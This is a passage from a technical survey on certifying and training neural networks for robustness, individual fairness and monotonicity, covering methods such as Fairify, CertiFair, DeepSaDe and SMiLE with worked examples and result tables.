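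*Distance neurons* avoid this limit by comparing features directly. Each one computes the largest value of |x_i − w_i| over all features i and adds a bias. With two features, both weights w_i equal to −1 and a bias of −1, its output on the unit square is max(x1, x2). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet its output changes by as much as the larger feature does. Two layers of distance neurons can compute any yes-or-no rule on yes-or-no features.

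Sorting also works, but networks that sort values only in pairs need more layers as the number of features grows. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined sorting with distance neurons in a network called SortNet. On CIFAR-10, it reached 40.4% certified accuracy when every colour value could change by up to 8 steps. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover all those changes, more than four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table above.

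## How can individual fairness be guaranteed for every possible person?

In the broader version of fairness from Dwork and colleagues, two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between the two people. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1, a slope limit like those used for robustness, except that the distance between inputs reflects a judgement about which differences should matter.

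The condition limits differences in probability, so it protects applicants only if the lender decides by random draw. A random draw treats applicants with approval probabilities of 51% and 49% almost the same, but a lender that approves everyone at 50% or above accepts the first and rejects the second. On a connected domain, only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision, can guarantee equal decisions for all similar people. Researchers therefore mostly limit the change in probability, or require equal decisions only for people who differ solely in the protected attribute (the narrow version of fairness).

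Dwork and colleagues use a linear program to find the best fair probabilities for a known list of people. The result covers only the people on that list, and the researchers describe extending it to everyone else as an additional challenge. A neural network gives every possible person a score, so guaranteeing its fairness requires a proof over the whole input space.

### Removing the protected attribute

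If leaving out the protected attribute is enough to pass the narrow test, why would anyone need a verifier for it?

Suppose a classifier's decision never depends on the applicant's sex. We can then enter "female" on every form without changing any decision, which gives us a classifier that doesn't use sex at all. A classifier without the attribute can therefore be as accurate as any provably fair one, which strengthens the objection.

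The same method can repair an unfair network. The lender can enter the same value of the attribute for everybody, or average the scores over all its values. Either change makes the network pass the narrow test without training or a solver. In the worked example, entering an age of 0.5 for everyone changes the score to max(2·x1, x1 + 0.5). Accuracy may fall, because the network learned its weights from people's real ages.

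Removing the attribute doesn't deal with features that stand in for it. Suppose the lender replaces age with the length of the applicant's credit history, h, and that h, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, always equals age. The new score, max(2·x1, x1 + h), equals the old one for every real applicant. At income 0, the youngest still scores 0 and the oldest still scores 1. Yet the network passes the narrow test, which compares people with the same income and credit history but different ages, and under this assumption no such people exist.

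*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this version of fairness too permissive for the same reason. A verifier for the narrow version is still useful to an auditor who can't change the network, or to a developer who wants to find the people for whom the network's decision depends on the attribute.

### When a limited influence is better than none

Removing the attribute can also make fair treatment impossible. Suppose an entrance test understates the ability of disadvantaged applicants by 0.1. A sensible metric then puts a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.6 at distance 0 from a non-disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.7. A rule that receives only the score has to treat 0.6 and 0.7 alike, and also 0.7 and 0.8, and so on. If it never favours a lower score, it must treat everyone alike. A rule that also receives the applicant's background can add 0.1 to the scores of disadvantaged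 applicants. Dwork and colleagues mention that some US colleges adjust test scores in this way.

In other cases, the attribute is relevant but should have only a small effect. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a hospital may want a network to use it without relying on it too heavily. The hospital could then set a limit of ε on the change in score, as REGLO did when it aimed for a limit of 0.01 for age on credit data. Unlike removing the attribute, proving that the network meets this limit keeps the information available while bounding its influence. A decision close to the cut-off can still change, however small ε is.

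### Choosing or learning the similarity metric

The broader version of fairness can account for stand-ins, but someone has to choose the metric. The simplest choice gives each feature a weight, with 0 for protected attributes and other features that should not count. If credit history has weight 0 in the example above, the youngest and oldest applicants with income 0 are at distance 0. Their scores differ by 1, so the network now fails. But credit history also helps predict repayment, and a weight of 0 rules out that use.

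Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, instead learn a metric from data, using an earlier method:

1. Train a linear model to predict the protected attribute from the other features.
2. Read off its weights, which show the directions in which a change of features makes one group look more likely.
3. Ignore differences along those directions and measure the rest with ordinary Euclidean distance.

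The result is a *Mahalanobis distance*, which can take combinations of features into account. For example, suppose the model predicts age from income and credit history with weights 0.6 and 0.8. The distance between two applicants is then |0.8 × (income difference) − 0.6 × (credit history difference)|. If one applicant's income is higher by 0.3 and credit history is longer by 0.4, the distance is 0. A fair network must then give both applicants the same probability, even though both features have nonzero weights in the metric.

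With such a metric, removing the attribute no longer guarantees fairness, because the network must also ignore certain combinations of the remaining features. The guarantee also depends on how well the linear model identifies features that stand in for the attribute. If a group is over-represented at both very low and very high values of a feature, a linear model may give that feature no weight. Correlation with age is also enough to reduce income's influence, whether or not the reduction is justified.

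Counterfactual fairness, in the causal sense that *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* describes, compares each person with the person they would have been if a protected attribute, such as age, had been different. A younger version of an applicant would also have a shorter credit history, so the comparison changes both and exposes credit history as a stand-in for age. However, it requires a causal model, which data alone often can't establish.

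Dwork and colleagues consider the metric one of the hardest parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also warns that defining the metric is not simple for policymakers.

A classifier can be proven fair and still discriminate if the metric is badly chosen. If the metric puts every two people at distance 1, any classifier counts as fair, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. If it puts them all at distance 0, only a constant classifier does. A correct verifier will also certify a classifier that discriminates by postcode if the metric treats postcode as a legitimate difference.

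### Certifying a limit on the change in probability

Benussi and colleagues compute an upper limit on how much the predicted probability can differ between any two people within distance δ of each other. (They write ε for the distance and δ for the change in output.) They put two copies of the network into a MIP, as for other relational properties, but they also have to encode the learned metric and the sigmoid that produces the probability.

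A local robustness verifier can ignore a final sigmoid, because the sigmoid never changes which side of the cut-off an output is on. But a limit on the difference between two people's outputs has to take the sigmoid into account, because the same change in its input can change the probability by different amounts. Raising the input from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%, while raising it from 4 to 5 only raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.3%. Benussi and colleagues divide the curve into pieces that each bend only one way, and enclose each piece between two straight lines. Where the curve bends upwards, a line joining the ends of the piece lies above it and a tangent lies below it. Where it bends downwards, the tangent lies above it and the joining line lies below it. With 32 grid points, the error was about 0.00001.

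The set of allowed differences under the Mahalanobis distance is an ellipsoid, but a MIP needs linear constraints, so the encoding encloses the set in a box. The certified limit is sound because the box covers every allowed pair, but it can be well above the true limit because the box also includes pairs that are too far apart. The income data has 40 features, and in 40 dimensions the corners of a cube are about six times as far from its centre as its faces are.

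When stopped after three minutes, the solver gave limits below the trivial one even for networks with thousands of neurons.

Benussi and colleagues also use the MIP in training. For every training example, the MIP finds a similar person whose predicted probability differs most from the example's, and the loss penalises the difference. This covers only people similar to those in the training examples, so the guarantee comes from certifying the finished network. The table compares this method with removing the protected attribute and with SenSR, which looks for such people by following gradients. All limits are for δ = 0.2 and the learned metric. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

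| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certified limit on the change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Attribute removed | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 |
| Adult income | SenSR | 69.4% | 74.3% | 0.063 |
| Adult income | MIP | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 |
| Credit card default | Attribute removed | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.230 |
| Credit card default | SenSR | 74.3% | 68.7% | 0.024 |
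| Credit card default | MIP | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.008 |
| German credit | Attribute removed | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.090 |
| German credit | SenSR | 70.5% | 71.9% | 0.107 |
| German credit | MIP | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.002 |

On the income data, removing race and sex left a limit of 85 percentage points on the difference between similar people's predictions, and MIP training lowered it to 0.6 points. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 71.5%, below the 76% from always predicting "low income". The higher balanced accuracy shows that the network still separates the classes, with fewer mistakes on the rarer one. MIP training took about five hours for a network with 64 neurons, compared with 23 seconds when race and sex were only removed.

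A difference of 0.6 points can still move someone across a cut-off. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) trained networks with the MIP method and then changed only the protected attribute of people in the test data. On the same income data, changing age altered the decision for 7.2% of them.

### CertiFair's verifier and its training loss

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) requires equal decisions instead of similar probabilities. Its verifier also joins two copies of the network and passes the result to PeregriNN, an existing sound and complete verifier. It first divides the domain into one partition for each combination of categorical values, so the number of partitions grows exponentially with the number of categorical features. It then reports the share of partitions without a counterexample.

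They used it to show that passing local checks is weak evidence of fairness over the whole domain. Of four networks trained on the income data with a local fairness penalty, three passed in all or nearly all of the tested neighbourhoods of data points, but in only 57% to 66% of the partitions.

CertiFair's training loss is meant to cover the whole input domain. Ideally, it would penalise the largest difference between the outputs for two similar people. That maximum is hard to compute at every training step, so Khedr and Shoukry replace it with an easier upper bound. The bound drops the condition that the two people are similar, so the loss penalises the largest difference between the outputs for any two people.

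Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if this bound reaches 0, but only a constant network can reach 0. In the worked example, a score of 2·x1 doesn't depend on age, yet the richest and poorest applicants' scores still differ by 2, so the penalty can't fall below 2. The loss pushes all scores together, including those that ought to differ. Training with it may reduce unfairness, but a useful guarantee has to come from running the verifier afterwards, as Khedr and Shoukry also recommend.

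In the table, the narrow test changes only the protected attribute. The wider test also allows small differences in numerical features.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy | Narrow test: partitions proved, before and after | Accuracy after | Wider test: partitions proved, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 84.6% | 2%, 98% | 82.3% | 6%, 100% | 82.3% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 15%, 93% | 72.7% | 9%, 95% | 73.0% |
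| COMPAS | 68.3% | 47%, 100% | 65.1% | 11%, 100% | 65.1% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 34%, 70% | 84.9% | 7%, 52% | 79.9% |

Only the COMPAS network passed the narrow test everywhere, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Removing the attribute would have given a 100% pass rate on every data set, but the comparison includes no network without it.

A partition passes the wider test only if everyone in it gets the same decision, because small steps connect all numerical values within it. The fully certified income network must therefore ignore every numerical feature to which the tolerance applies and decide by categories alone. The categories are informative enough for it to reach 82.3% accuracy. On the law school data, the share of positive decisions fell from 21.5% to 9.1%.

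### No ordinary network passed Fairify

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, check networks that developers have already trained. Their tool works in four steps:

1. It divides the domain into small partitions.
2. In each partition, it removes the neurons that are provably off for every input. This doesn't change the network's output there.
3. It asks an SMT solver for two people who differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions.
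4. If the solver runs out of time, it also removes neurons that were almost always off in simulations. A proof then applies only to the smaller network, which the developer can use instead of the original.

The solver alone couldn't settle the question in days, whereas Fairify settled most queries within an hour. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks from the data-science site Kaggle and earlier research. According to Zhang and Sun, Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of them, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

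This isn't surprising, because ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, and one unfairly treated pair of people is enough to refute fairness. The pair may be unrealistic, since the domain contains combinations of features that nobody has, so the tally doesn't show how many real people the unfairness affects.

Ma and colleagues measured this for networks from Fairify and a later verifier, *FairQuant* (2024). On average across nine combinations of data set and attribute, changing the protected attribute could alter the decision for 10.6% of people in the data and 4.8% of random inputs. The share of people was highest for age in COMPAS, at 45%. Their repair tool, ProF, lowered the averages to 0.43% and 0.33%. It took about 18 seconds per network and reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. Entering a fixed value for the protected attribute would have lowered both averages to zero.

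Fairify can also check a smaller group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A proof for one partition remains valid even if another partition has a counterexample, so a developer can learn in which partitions the network is fair. Biswas and Rajan also let users tolerate small differences in other features, such as a five-year difference in age. If the tolerance applies over the whole domain, a chain of small steps again connects all ages, so only a network that ignores age can pass.

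Later verifiers haven't removed the difficulty. Zhang and Sun say that FairQuant combines symbolic analysis with repeated refinement, and that such methods still leave some cases undecided. Athavale and colleagues' confidence-based verifier avoids the problem of small steps, but its proofs cover only confident decisions.

### Training that starts from a fair network

Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair network and try to make every training step preserve its fairness, so that they don't have to verify the trained network.

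A network whose weights are all zero is fair because it gives everyone the same answer, but it hardly learns. Zhang and Sun therefore start with tiny random weights and use Fairify to check that the network is fair. Fairify proved the starting networks fair on all six data sets, taking between 2 and 38 minutes. These networks are not yet useful. The one for the income data was 75.4% accurate, about as good as giving everyone the same answer.

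Training then uses *randomised response*. Each time an example is used, the program keeps the person's true protected attribute with probability p and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. If a fair network has a weight of 0 on the attribute, and the randomised values push this weight up and down equally on average, its expected change is zero.

The theorem makes this more general. It assumes that the current network is fair and that certain derivatives, which show how neurons respond to their weights, average to zero over the randomised values. It concludes that the network after one update "is expected to be individually fair". The next proposition states that the trained network is *guaranteed* to be fair, which doesn't follow, for three reasons:

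- **Chance.** An average of zero doesn't mean that every update is zero. Suppose the attribute is coded as −1 or 1 and each value is equally likely. In a batch of 64 examples, the two values occur equally often only about 10% of the time. In most other batches, the weight moves slightly away from 0. The score then depends on the attribute, and people very close to the cut-off can get different decisions. The next step also no longer starts from a fair network. Zhang and Sun's own probability bound makes large deviations unlikely in large samples, but not impossible.
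- **Approximation.** The proof treats the network as linear in its weights during an update, which is accurate only for very small steps. It also lets the variance of the neurons' values go to zero.
- **The starting point.** The proof assumes that scores are equal for all values of the attribute, while Fairify proves only that decisions are equal. A network with tiny random weights can give everyone the same decision even though its scores depend slightly on the attribute.

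The condition on the derivatives also constrains p. Suppose an attribute has two values, and a neuron's derivatives for them are a and b. If the average has to be zero whichever value is the true one, then p·a + (1 − p)·b = 0 and p·b + (1 − p)·a = 0. Subtracting gives (2p − 1)·(a − b) = 0. Unless both derivatives are zero, p must be 1/2, so a coin toss replaces the attribute. Training then gets no information about the attribute, much as if the developer had removed it, but this doesn't give the exact guarantee that removal does.

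The trained networks did very well in the tests. The table gives averages over nine combinations of data set and attribute. LCIFR is a certified-training method that first maps similar people to nearby internal representations, and U-DIF adds a fairness bound to the loss.

| Training method | What its guarantee covers | Test decisions that don't depend on the attribute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
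| Ordinary | nothing | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| LCIFR | surroundings of given people | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| U-DIF | distributions of people close to the data | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| MIP training, Benussi and colleagues | change in probability, once certified | 94.2% | 75.3% |
| Randomised response, Zhang and Sun | fairness in expectation | 100% | 80.2% |

The perfect score covers only the people in the test data, of whom there are 6,512 in the income data. If the attribute affected 1 in 2,000 people like them, a test of this size would miss the effect about 4% of the time. Running Fairify on the trained networks would have directly tested the claim of a full guarantee, but Zhang and Sun consider this unnecessary.

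They report that 100 passes through the income data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The 122 seconds exclude the 38 minutes Fairify needed to prove the starting network fair. Including that proof, the first network takes about 40 minutes, roughly five times as long as LCIFR.

Zhang and Sun don't compare their method with removing the attribute, which takes no extra time and satisfies their definition of fairness exactly. Their method also can't be more accurate than every network without the attribute, because fixing the attribute at one value in a truly fair network gives a network that makes the same decisions without using it. On the income data, they report 83.2% accuracy, and Benussi and colleagues got 83.1% after removing race and sex, although the networks and data preparation differed.

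### Fair treatment of individuals can leave groups far apart

An individually fair classifier can still approve one group much more often than another. Suppose everyone in the first group has an income of 0.3, everyone in the second has 0.7, and the metric is the difference in income. A lender that sets each person's chance of approval equal to their income satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly, but approves 30% of the first group and 70% of the second.

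The metric determines how large this gap can be. If the groups are equally large, we can pair each member of one with a member of the other. The approval chances within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' approval rates differ by at most the average distance within pairs. The smallest such average over all pairings is the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is 0.4 in the example. Dwork and colleagues show that individual fairness implies nearly equal approval rates if and only if this distance is small.

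Equal approval rates don't imply individual fairness either. A lender could approve the same proportion of each group but choose the strongest applicants from one and the weakest from the other, thus rejecting strong applicants because of their group.

Experiments by Benussi and colleagues show that individual and group fairness can be only loosely linked. They measured group fairness by the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between two groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. On the income data, the certified limit on the change in probability was 0.848 after removing the attribute and 0.006 with MIP training, but the group gap fell only from 0.66 to 0.60. On the German credit data, the group gap fell from 0.38 to 0.30. A lender that also needs similar rates across groups has to add that as a separate requirement. A method by Dwork and colleagues forces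 equal rates while keeping the treatment of similar people as similar as possible.

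## Can one method enforce any of these properties?

Most of the enforcement methods so far work for only one property. Non-negative weights give monotonicity but not fairness, and an abstention class helps only with robustness. A lender with several requirements, or with a rule of its own, would rather have one training method that accepts the requirement as an input. Francobaldi and colleagues knew of only two methods that combined this generality with a full guarantee, DeepSaDe and the first version of SMiLE. Both could handle only properties of a single input, so the team extended SMiLE to properties that compare two inputs and tested it on monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness.

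### Setting the last layer with a solver

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) trains networks to obey rules of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition C". For example, one rule says that a loan applicant with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history must be refused.

A network's output depends directly only on its last layer. If we know limits on everything that can enter this layer, we only need last-layer weights that satisfy the rule for all values within those limits. At each training step, DeepSaDe does the following:

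1. It computes an interval for each value entering the last layer, working forward from the box of inputs. The features in condition P, here salary and credit history, also go straight to the last layer, so that a solver can refer to them there.
2. It tries a few sets of last-layer weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and keeps the furthest one that satisfies the rule everywhere within the intervals.
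3. If none does, a MaxSMT solver searches nearby weights. This kind of solver must satisfy the hard constraints, here the rule, and satisfies as many soft constraints as possible. Each soft constraint asks for a good prediction on one training example.
4. It saves the network if it is the best so far on validation data, and then updates the earlier layers by ordinary gradient descent.

Updating the earlier layers changes the intervals, so the network may break the rule until DeepSaDe next sets the last layer. DeepSaDe therefore saves networks only before such an update. Goyal and colleagues set the limits of the input box to the smallest and largest values in the training data, so the guarantee does not cover an applicant richer than everyone in that data.

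The table compares DeepSaDe with networks trained with a penalty for violations, except for the digits, where the comparison is with an ordinary network. Where two penalties were tried, the table shows the more accurate network.

| Task and rule | DeepSaDe | Comparison | Training time: DeepSaDe, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending: total below income, going out below 5% of income | error 38.4 | error 30.5 | 28 h, 4 min |
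| Loans: none for a low salary without credit history | 80.0% correct | 80.2% correct | 7 min, 45 s |
| Music genre: Beatles songs are rock or pop | 80.1% correct | 82.5% correct | 1.8 h, 2 min |
| Four handwritten digits: the sum is above 10 | 6.6% fully correct | 23.9% fully correct | 63 h, 54 min |
| Sushi preferences: the ranking is consistent | 11.1% fully correct | 4.1% fully correct | 4.9 h, 5 min |

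Networks trained with the penalties still had violations that a test on data points could miss. On the loan data, all test predictions obeyed the rule, but the verifier Marabou found violations within 0.1 of about one applicant in 500. On the household data, 93.5% of test predictions obeyed the rules, but Marabou found violations near 97% of the data points. DeepSaDe left no violations, but its training took 10 to 500 times as long, mostly because of the solver. It can also severely reduce accuracy, as it did on the digits.

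### Clipping a large network between two small ones

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), in *SMLE*, also correct the last layer, but they don't compute intervals from the earlier layers. Their network learns its own limits and has a design that enforces them. (They later changed the name to SMiLE.) It has four parts:

- The *backbone*, h, can be any network. It turns the input into a short list of numbers, called an embedding.
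- Two much smaller *bound networks* compute a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embedding.
- A clipping step moves any number outside its limits to the nearest limit.
- A linear output layer, g, computes the output from the clipped embedding.

The whole network therefore computes

f(x) = g(clip(h(x); lower(x), upper(x))), where clip(z; l, u) = max(l, min(u, z)).

To check a property, a solver searches for an input x and an embedding within the limits at x that together violate the property. The solver never evaluates the backbone. Clipping keeps the real embedding within the limits at x whatever the backbone computes, so the search covers everything the network can do. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the network has none. But the search also covers embeddings that the backbone never produces, so a counterexample may not be a real violation.

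The worked example fits this design if its two neurons form the backbone and g adds their outputs. Both limits for the first neuron are x1 + x2, its exact output. For the second neuron, the band used earlier gives the limits (x1 − x2)/2 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5. Its output always stays within these limits, so clipping never changes it. Suppose the lender wants a proof that no score exceeds 2. At (1, 1), the second neuron's upper limit is 0.5, so the solver reports a score of 2.5, although the real score is 2. Training might move this upper limit to 1 − x2, which is also never below the neuron's output. The highest permitted score would then be 1 + x1, which is at most 2, so the check would succeed without any change to the network's scores.

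How long the check takes depends on the bound networks and the output layer, which the developer can keep small. If the bound networks are linear and the property consists of linear inequalities, the basic check takes polynomial time, however large the backbone is. After every gradient step in training, a solver looks for a strong counterexample and makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes it. A final phase repeats these corrections without the gradient steps.

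Francobaldi and Lombardi tested the method on synthetic functions, on forecasts whose consecutive values must not differ too much, and on classifiers that must never assign two incompatible labels. Every network they trained with the method had zero violations. On the synthetic functions, ordinary networks trained on corrected labels violated the property on more than half of the test examples in the worst cases. Correcting each prediction afterwards also gives a guarantee, but it made predictions up to about 8,000 times slower on the incompatible-labels task. The clipped networks were about twice as slow as ordinary ones.

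Francobaldi's doctoral thesis (2026) found that 15% of the counterexamples returned by the search were false for networks trained only for accuracy. Training had moved the upper and lower limits apart, which gave the backbone more freedom. A penalty on the distance between the limits reduced the share of false counterexamples to below 2% in the best cases, without making predictions noticeably worse.

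### Searching for a violating pair

The extension to two inputs uses the pattern shared by monotonicity, robustness and fairness, so only the limits on the feature and output differences change from one property to the next. A MIP chooses two inputs, x' and x'', and an embedding for each, z' and z''. It looks for the largest violation under these constraints:

- x' and x'' lie in the declared box, and their feature differences lie within the property's limits.
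- z' lies within the bound networks' limits at x'.
- z'' lies within the bound networks' limits at x''.
- The violation is the amount by which g(z') − g(z'') falls outside its allowed range.

The search is sound because any real pair of inputs has two clipped embeddings that meet these constraints. If the MIP has no solution with a positive violation, no pair in the box violates the property.

The bound is less precise without the backbone. In the worked example with δ = 0.1 and the original band, the constraints allow the two scores to differ by as much as 1.5·Δ1 + 0.5·Δ2 + 0.5, where Δ1 and Δ2 are the differences in income and age. The maximum is 0.7, the same as for the ordinary two-copy MIP before splitting. But splitting can't lower it to the true 0.2 here, because the constraints no longer contain the neurons.

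### Training until the search finds nothing

The first version's training failed for pairs. It corrected only the output layer, while the limits stayed far apart. The MIP could then place z' and z'' at opposite corners of their boxes, and the only way to make the outputs agree was to shrink the output layer until the network was almost constant. The new version also adjusts the bound networks, in three phases:

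1. **Warm-up.** Gradient training makes the output accurate whether the embedding comes from the backbone or from either bound network. It also penalises embeddings outside the limits. Without this phase, the lower limit often rose above the upper one, which blocked most of the gradients.
2. **Main training.** The MIP finds a violating pair, and the loss adds λ times the size of its violation to the prediction error. Each step adjusts the weights to lower the loss and then raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation, a scheme called *dual ascent*. Once the pair no longer violates the property, the MIP looks for another.
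3. **Post-training.** The prediction error drops out of the loss. The MIP finds a violating pair, gradient steps remove the violation while keeping the bound networks and output layer close to their previous weights, and the MIP searches again. This continues until the MIP proves that no violating pair remains or the algorithm reaches its step limit.

The main phase must prevent training from lowering the penalty without reducing the violation. Because the output layer is linear, the worst embeddings always lie at corners of their boxes. If training stored a corner as plain numbers, a tiny shift of one limit would put it outside the box, and the violation would seem to disappear. SMiLE instead records which limits form the corner, so the corner moves with them and the violation shrinks only if the permitted outputs really get closer.

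A training step can use any violating pair, so the solver stops at the first one it finds, and only the final proof needs a complete search. In the experiments, the solver started with a two-second limit and doubled it whenever it had no answer, for up to eight rounds.

No theorem guarantees that post-training ends with zero violations, though a constant network would satisfy all three properties. If violations remain, the MIP solver still proves an upper limit on their size. For example, if the target was ε = 0.2 and this limit is 0.05, the lender knows that scores differ by at most 0.25, which is a full guarantee of a weaker property. However, the printed algorithm computes this limit before the last correction of the weights, so the MIP needs to be run once more to get a limit for the final network.

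### Results for the three properties

Francobaldi and colleagues trained 39 networks for these tests, and all of them reached zero violations. Each had an embedding of eight numbers.

| Test | Backbone | Each bound network |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | five hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons | one hidden layer of 32 neurons |
| Robustness | six convolutional layers and a layer of 32 neurons | linear |
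| Fairness | two hidden layers of 32 neurons | one hidden layer of 4 neurons |

**Monotonicity.** Each of the nine tasks was to fit an increasing function to the one-input curve y = x + α·sin(ωx), which falls in places if α·ω exceeds 1. The conference paper uses α = 2, 3 and 4 and ω = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so one of its nine curves never falls. Francobaldi's thesis replaces 0.4 with 1, which makes all nine fall somewhere. The thesis's networks followed the curves where they rose and flattened out where the curves fell. They reached an R² of between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. No increasing function can fit these curves perfectly, and on the hardest one, with α = 4 and ω = 1, the best possible R² is only about 0.96.

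The guarantee in the thesis's test is approximate. It requires f(x') ≤ f(x'') + ε whenever x' ≤ x'', where ε is a small positive tolerance. The output can therefore fall as the input rises, but by at most ε, however far apart the inputs are. COMET's upper envelope could make such a network exactly monotonic without raising any output by more than ε, but every prediction would require running a solver.

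**Robustness.** The networks had to tell handwritten zeros from other digits in MNIST, with a positive logit meaning "zero". The property limits the change in the logit to ε when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most δ. If the logit is above ε or below −ε, no allowed change can alter the label, so the system can certify the prediction with one comparison. Otherwise, it issues a warning.

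The table compares SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, a certified-training method that has to certify each test image separately. Figures are percentages for the first 1,000 test images. "Attacked" means accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack, and "verified" means the share of images that get both the correct label and a certificate. The SMiLE figures are averages over ε = 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

| δ | Ordinary network: clean, attacked | CROWN-IBP: clean, verified | SMiLE: clean, attacked, verified |
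|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.6, 99.5 | 100.0, 99.9 | 98.8, 98.5, 97.6 |
| 0.025 | 99.6, 98.4 | 99.8, 99.6 | 98.6, 97.9, 96.4 |
| 0.050 | 99.6, 90.4 | 99.7, 99.2 | 97.9, 96.1, 94.3 |
| 0.075 | 99.6, 75.7 | 99.6, 99.2 | 97.1, 94.2, 92.4 |
| 0.100 | 99.6, 66.8 | 99.6, 99.0 | 95.9, 92.2, 90.6 |

CROWN-IBP is more accurate than SMiLE at every δ, and its lead in verified accuracy grows from 2.3 to 8.4 points. High percentages are also easy to reach on this task because only about a tenth of the digits are zeros. A network that always answers "not zero" would have a verified accuracy of roughly 90% at any δ, and SMiLE's 90.6% at δ = 0.1 is hardly better.

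SMiLE's advantage over CROWN-IBP is speed. Training took 7,717 seconds on average with SMiLE, compared with 14,138 for CROWN-IBP and 136 for the ordinary network. Predicting and verifying the test images took 0.03 seconds with SMiLE and 11.20 seconds with CROWN-IBP.

A smaller ε doesn't require lower accuracy. Multiplying the output layer by 0.6 turns a network that satisfies the property with ε = 1.25 into one that satisfies it with ε = 0.75, and all labels and certificates stay the same. The thesis recommends the largest ε tested, and at δ = 0.1 it reports clean accuracy of 97.2% for ε = 1.25 and 94.4% for ε = 0.75, but this difference must come from the training.

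**Fairness.** Francobaldi and colleagues tested fairness with race as the protected attribute on Compas (3,168 defendants), Law (67,578 law-school applicants) and Crime (1,198 US communities). For Crime, the attribute records whether more than 6% of a community's residents are non-Caucasian. They measured unfairness as the largest change in output from flipping this attribute in any test example. On all three data sets, SMiLE networks were much less unfair by this measure than ordinary networks and about as accurate. The SMiLE networks were also more accurate than networks trained with CertiFair's fairness loss, and usually at least as fair.

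Unlike CertiFair's loss, SMiLE also gives a proven limit on this change for every possible input. On Compas, the strictest limit was 0.2 on the logit, which lets race move a predicted probability from about 47.5% to 52.5%. On Law, the limits ranged from 1 to 5, and a limit of 5 allows a move from 8% to 92%, which few people would call fair. The comparison again leaves out a network that never receives race.

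### The backbone can shift the output by at most ε

The MIP's constraints allow x' and x'' to be the same input, because all three properties permit a difference of 0 in every feature. Even then, the MIP chooses z' and z'' separately, so z' can be the embedding with the highest permitted output at that input and z'' the one with the lowest. The MIP counts this pair as a violation if the gap between the outputs exceeds ε, even though a real network gives only one output for each input.

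A SMiLE network can therefore reach zero violations only if the range of permitted outputs is at most ε wide at every input. Clipping keeps the output within this range, so the backbone can change it by at most ε. For exact monotonicity, ε is 0, so the range shrinks to a single value that the bound networks alone determine.

Francobaldi's thesis makes this point for monotonicity and gives it as the reason for the tolerance. The limit for robustness and fairness, and the consequences below, are inferences from the published constraints. Francobaldi and colleagues do not state them, but they do concede that ignoring the backbone "may result in over-enforcement", meaning training may restrict the network more than the property requires. The argument above gives a lower bound on this excess restriction.

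The worked example has a true maximum change of 0.2 for δ = 0.1, but linear bound networks can't prove this without changing some scores. A linear upper bound on the score must be at least 2 at (1, 0) and at least 1 at (0, 1), so it is at least 1.5 at the centre of the square. A linear lower bound is at most 0 at (0, 0) and at most 2 at (1, 1), so it is at most 1 at the centre. The span there is at least 0.5, so for any smaller ε, training has to clip scores that already satisfied the property.

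On MNIST, the consequence is more serious. Let L(x) and U(x) be the lowest and highest logits permitted at image x. With zero violations, U(x) − L(x'') is at most ε for every image x'' within δ of x. Suppose the network certifies x as a zero, so f(x) is above ε. Then

L(x'') ≥ U(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − ε > 0.

Every permitted logit is therefore positive at x and at every image within δ of it. One permitted logit is the output of g when its inputs are the lower limits. The bound networks in this test were linear, so that logit is a linear function of the pixels. The same argument works for negative logits. A linear classifier that uses this function therefore gives the same label as SMiLE on every certified image, and its label also stays the same within δ of that image.

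SMiLE's verified accuracy on MNIST therefore can't exceed that of a linear classifier within the same network. The convolutional backbone can improve accuracy only on images that trigger a warning. This probably explains much of the gap to CROWN-IBP, which certifies a deep network's own decisions, although requiring a global guarantee also contributes. Larger bound networks would allow more complex certified decisions but would make the MIP harder to solve.

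In the fairness tests, the backbone could change the output more when the guarantee was weaker. It could shift the logit a long way on Law with ε = 5, but on COMPAS with ε = 0.2, bound networks with four hidden neurons had to determine nearly all of the output. SMiLE's good accuracy on COMPAS is consistent with the earlier finding that 37 parameters are enough for a competitive monotonic network on that dataset.

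Properties that constrain one input at a time don't have this problem. If the only requirement is that no score exceeds 2, the permitted outputs at each input can include every score up to 2, and the backbone can use that whole range.

### What a less restrictive search would need

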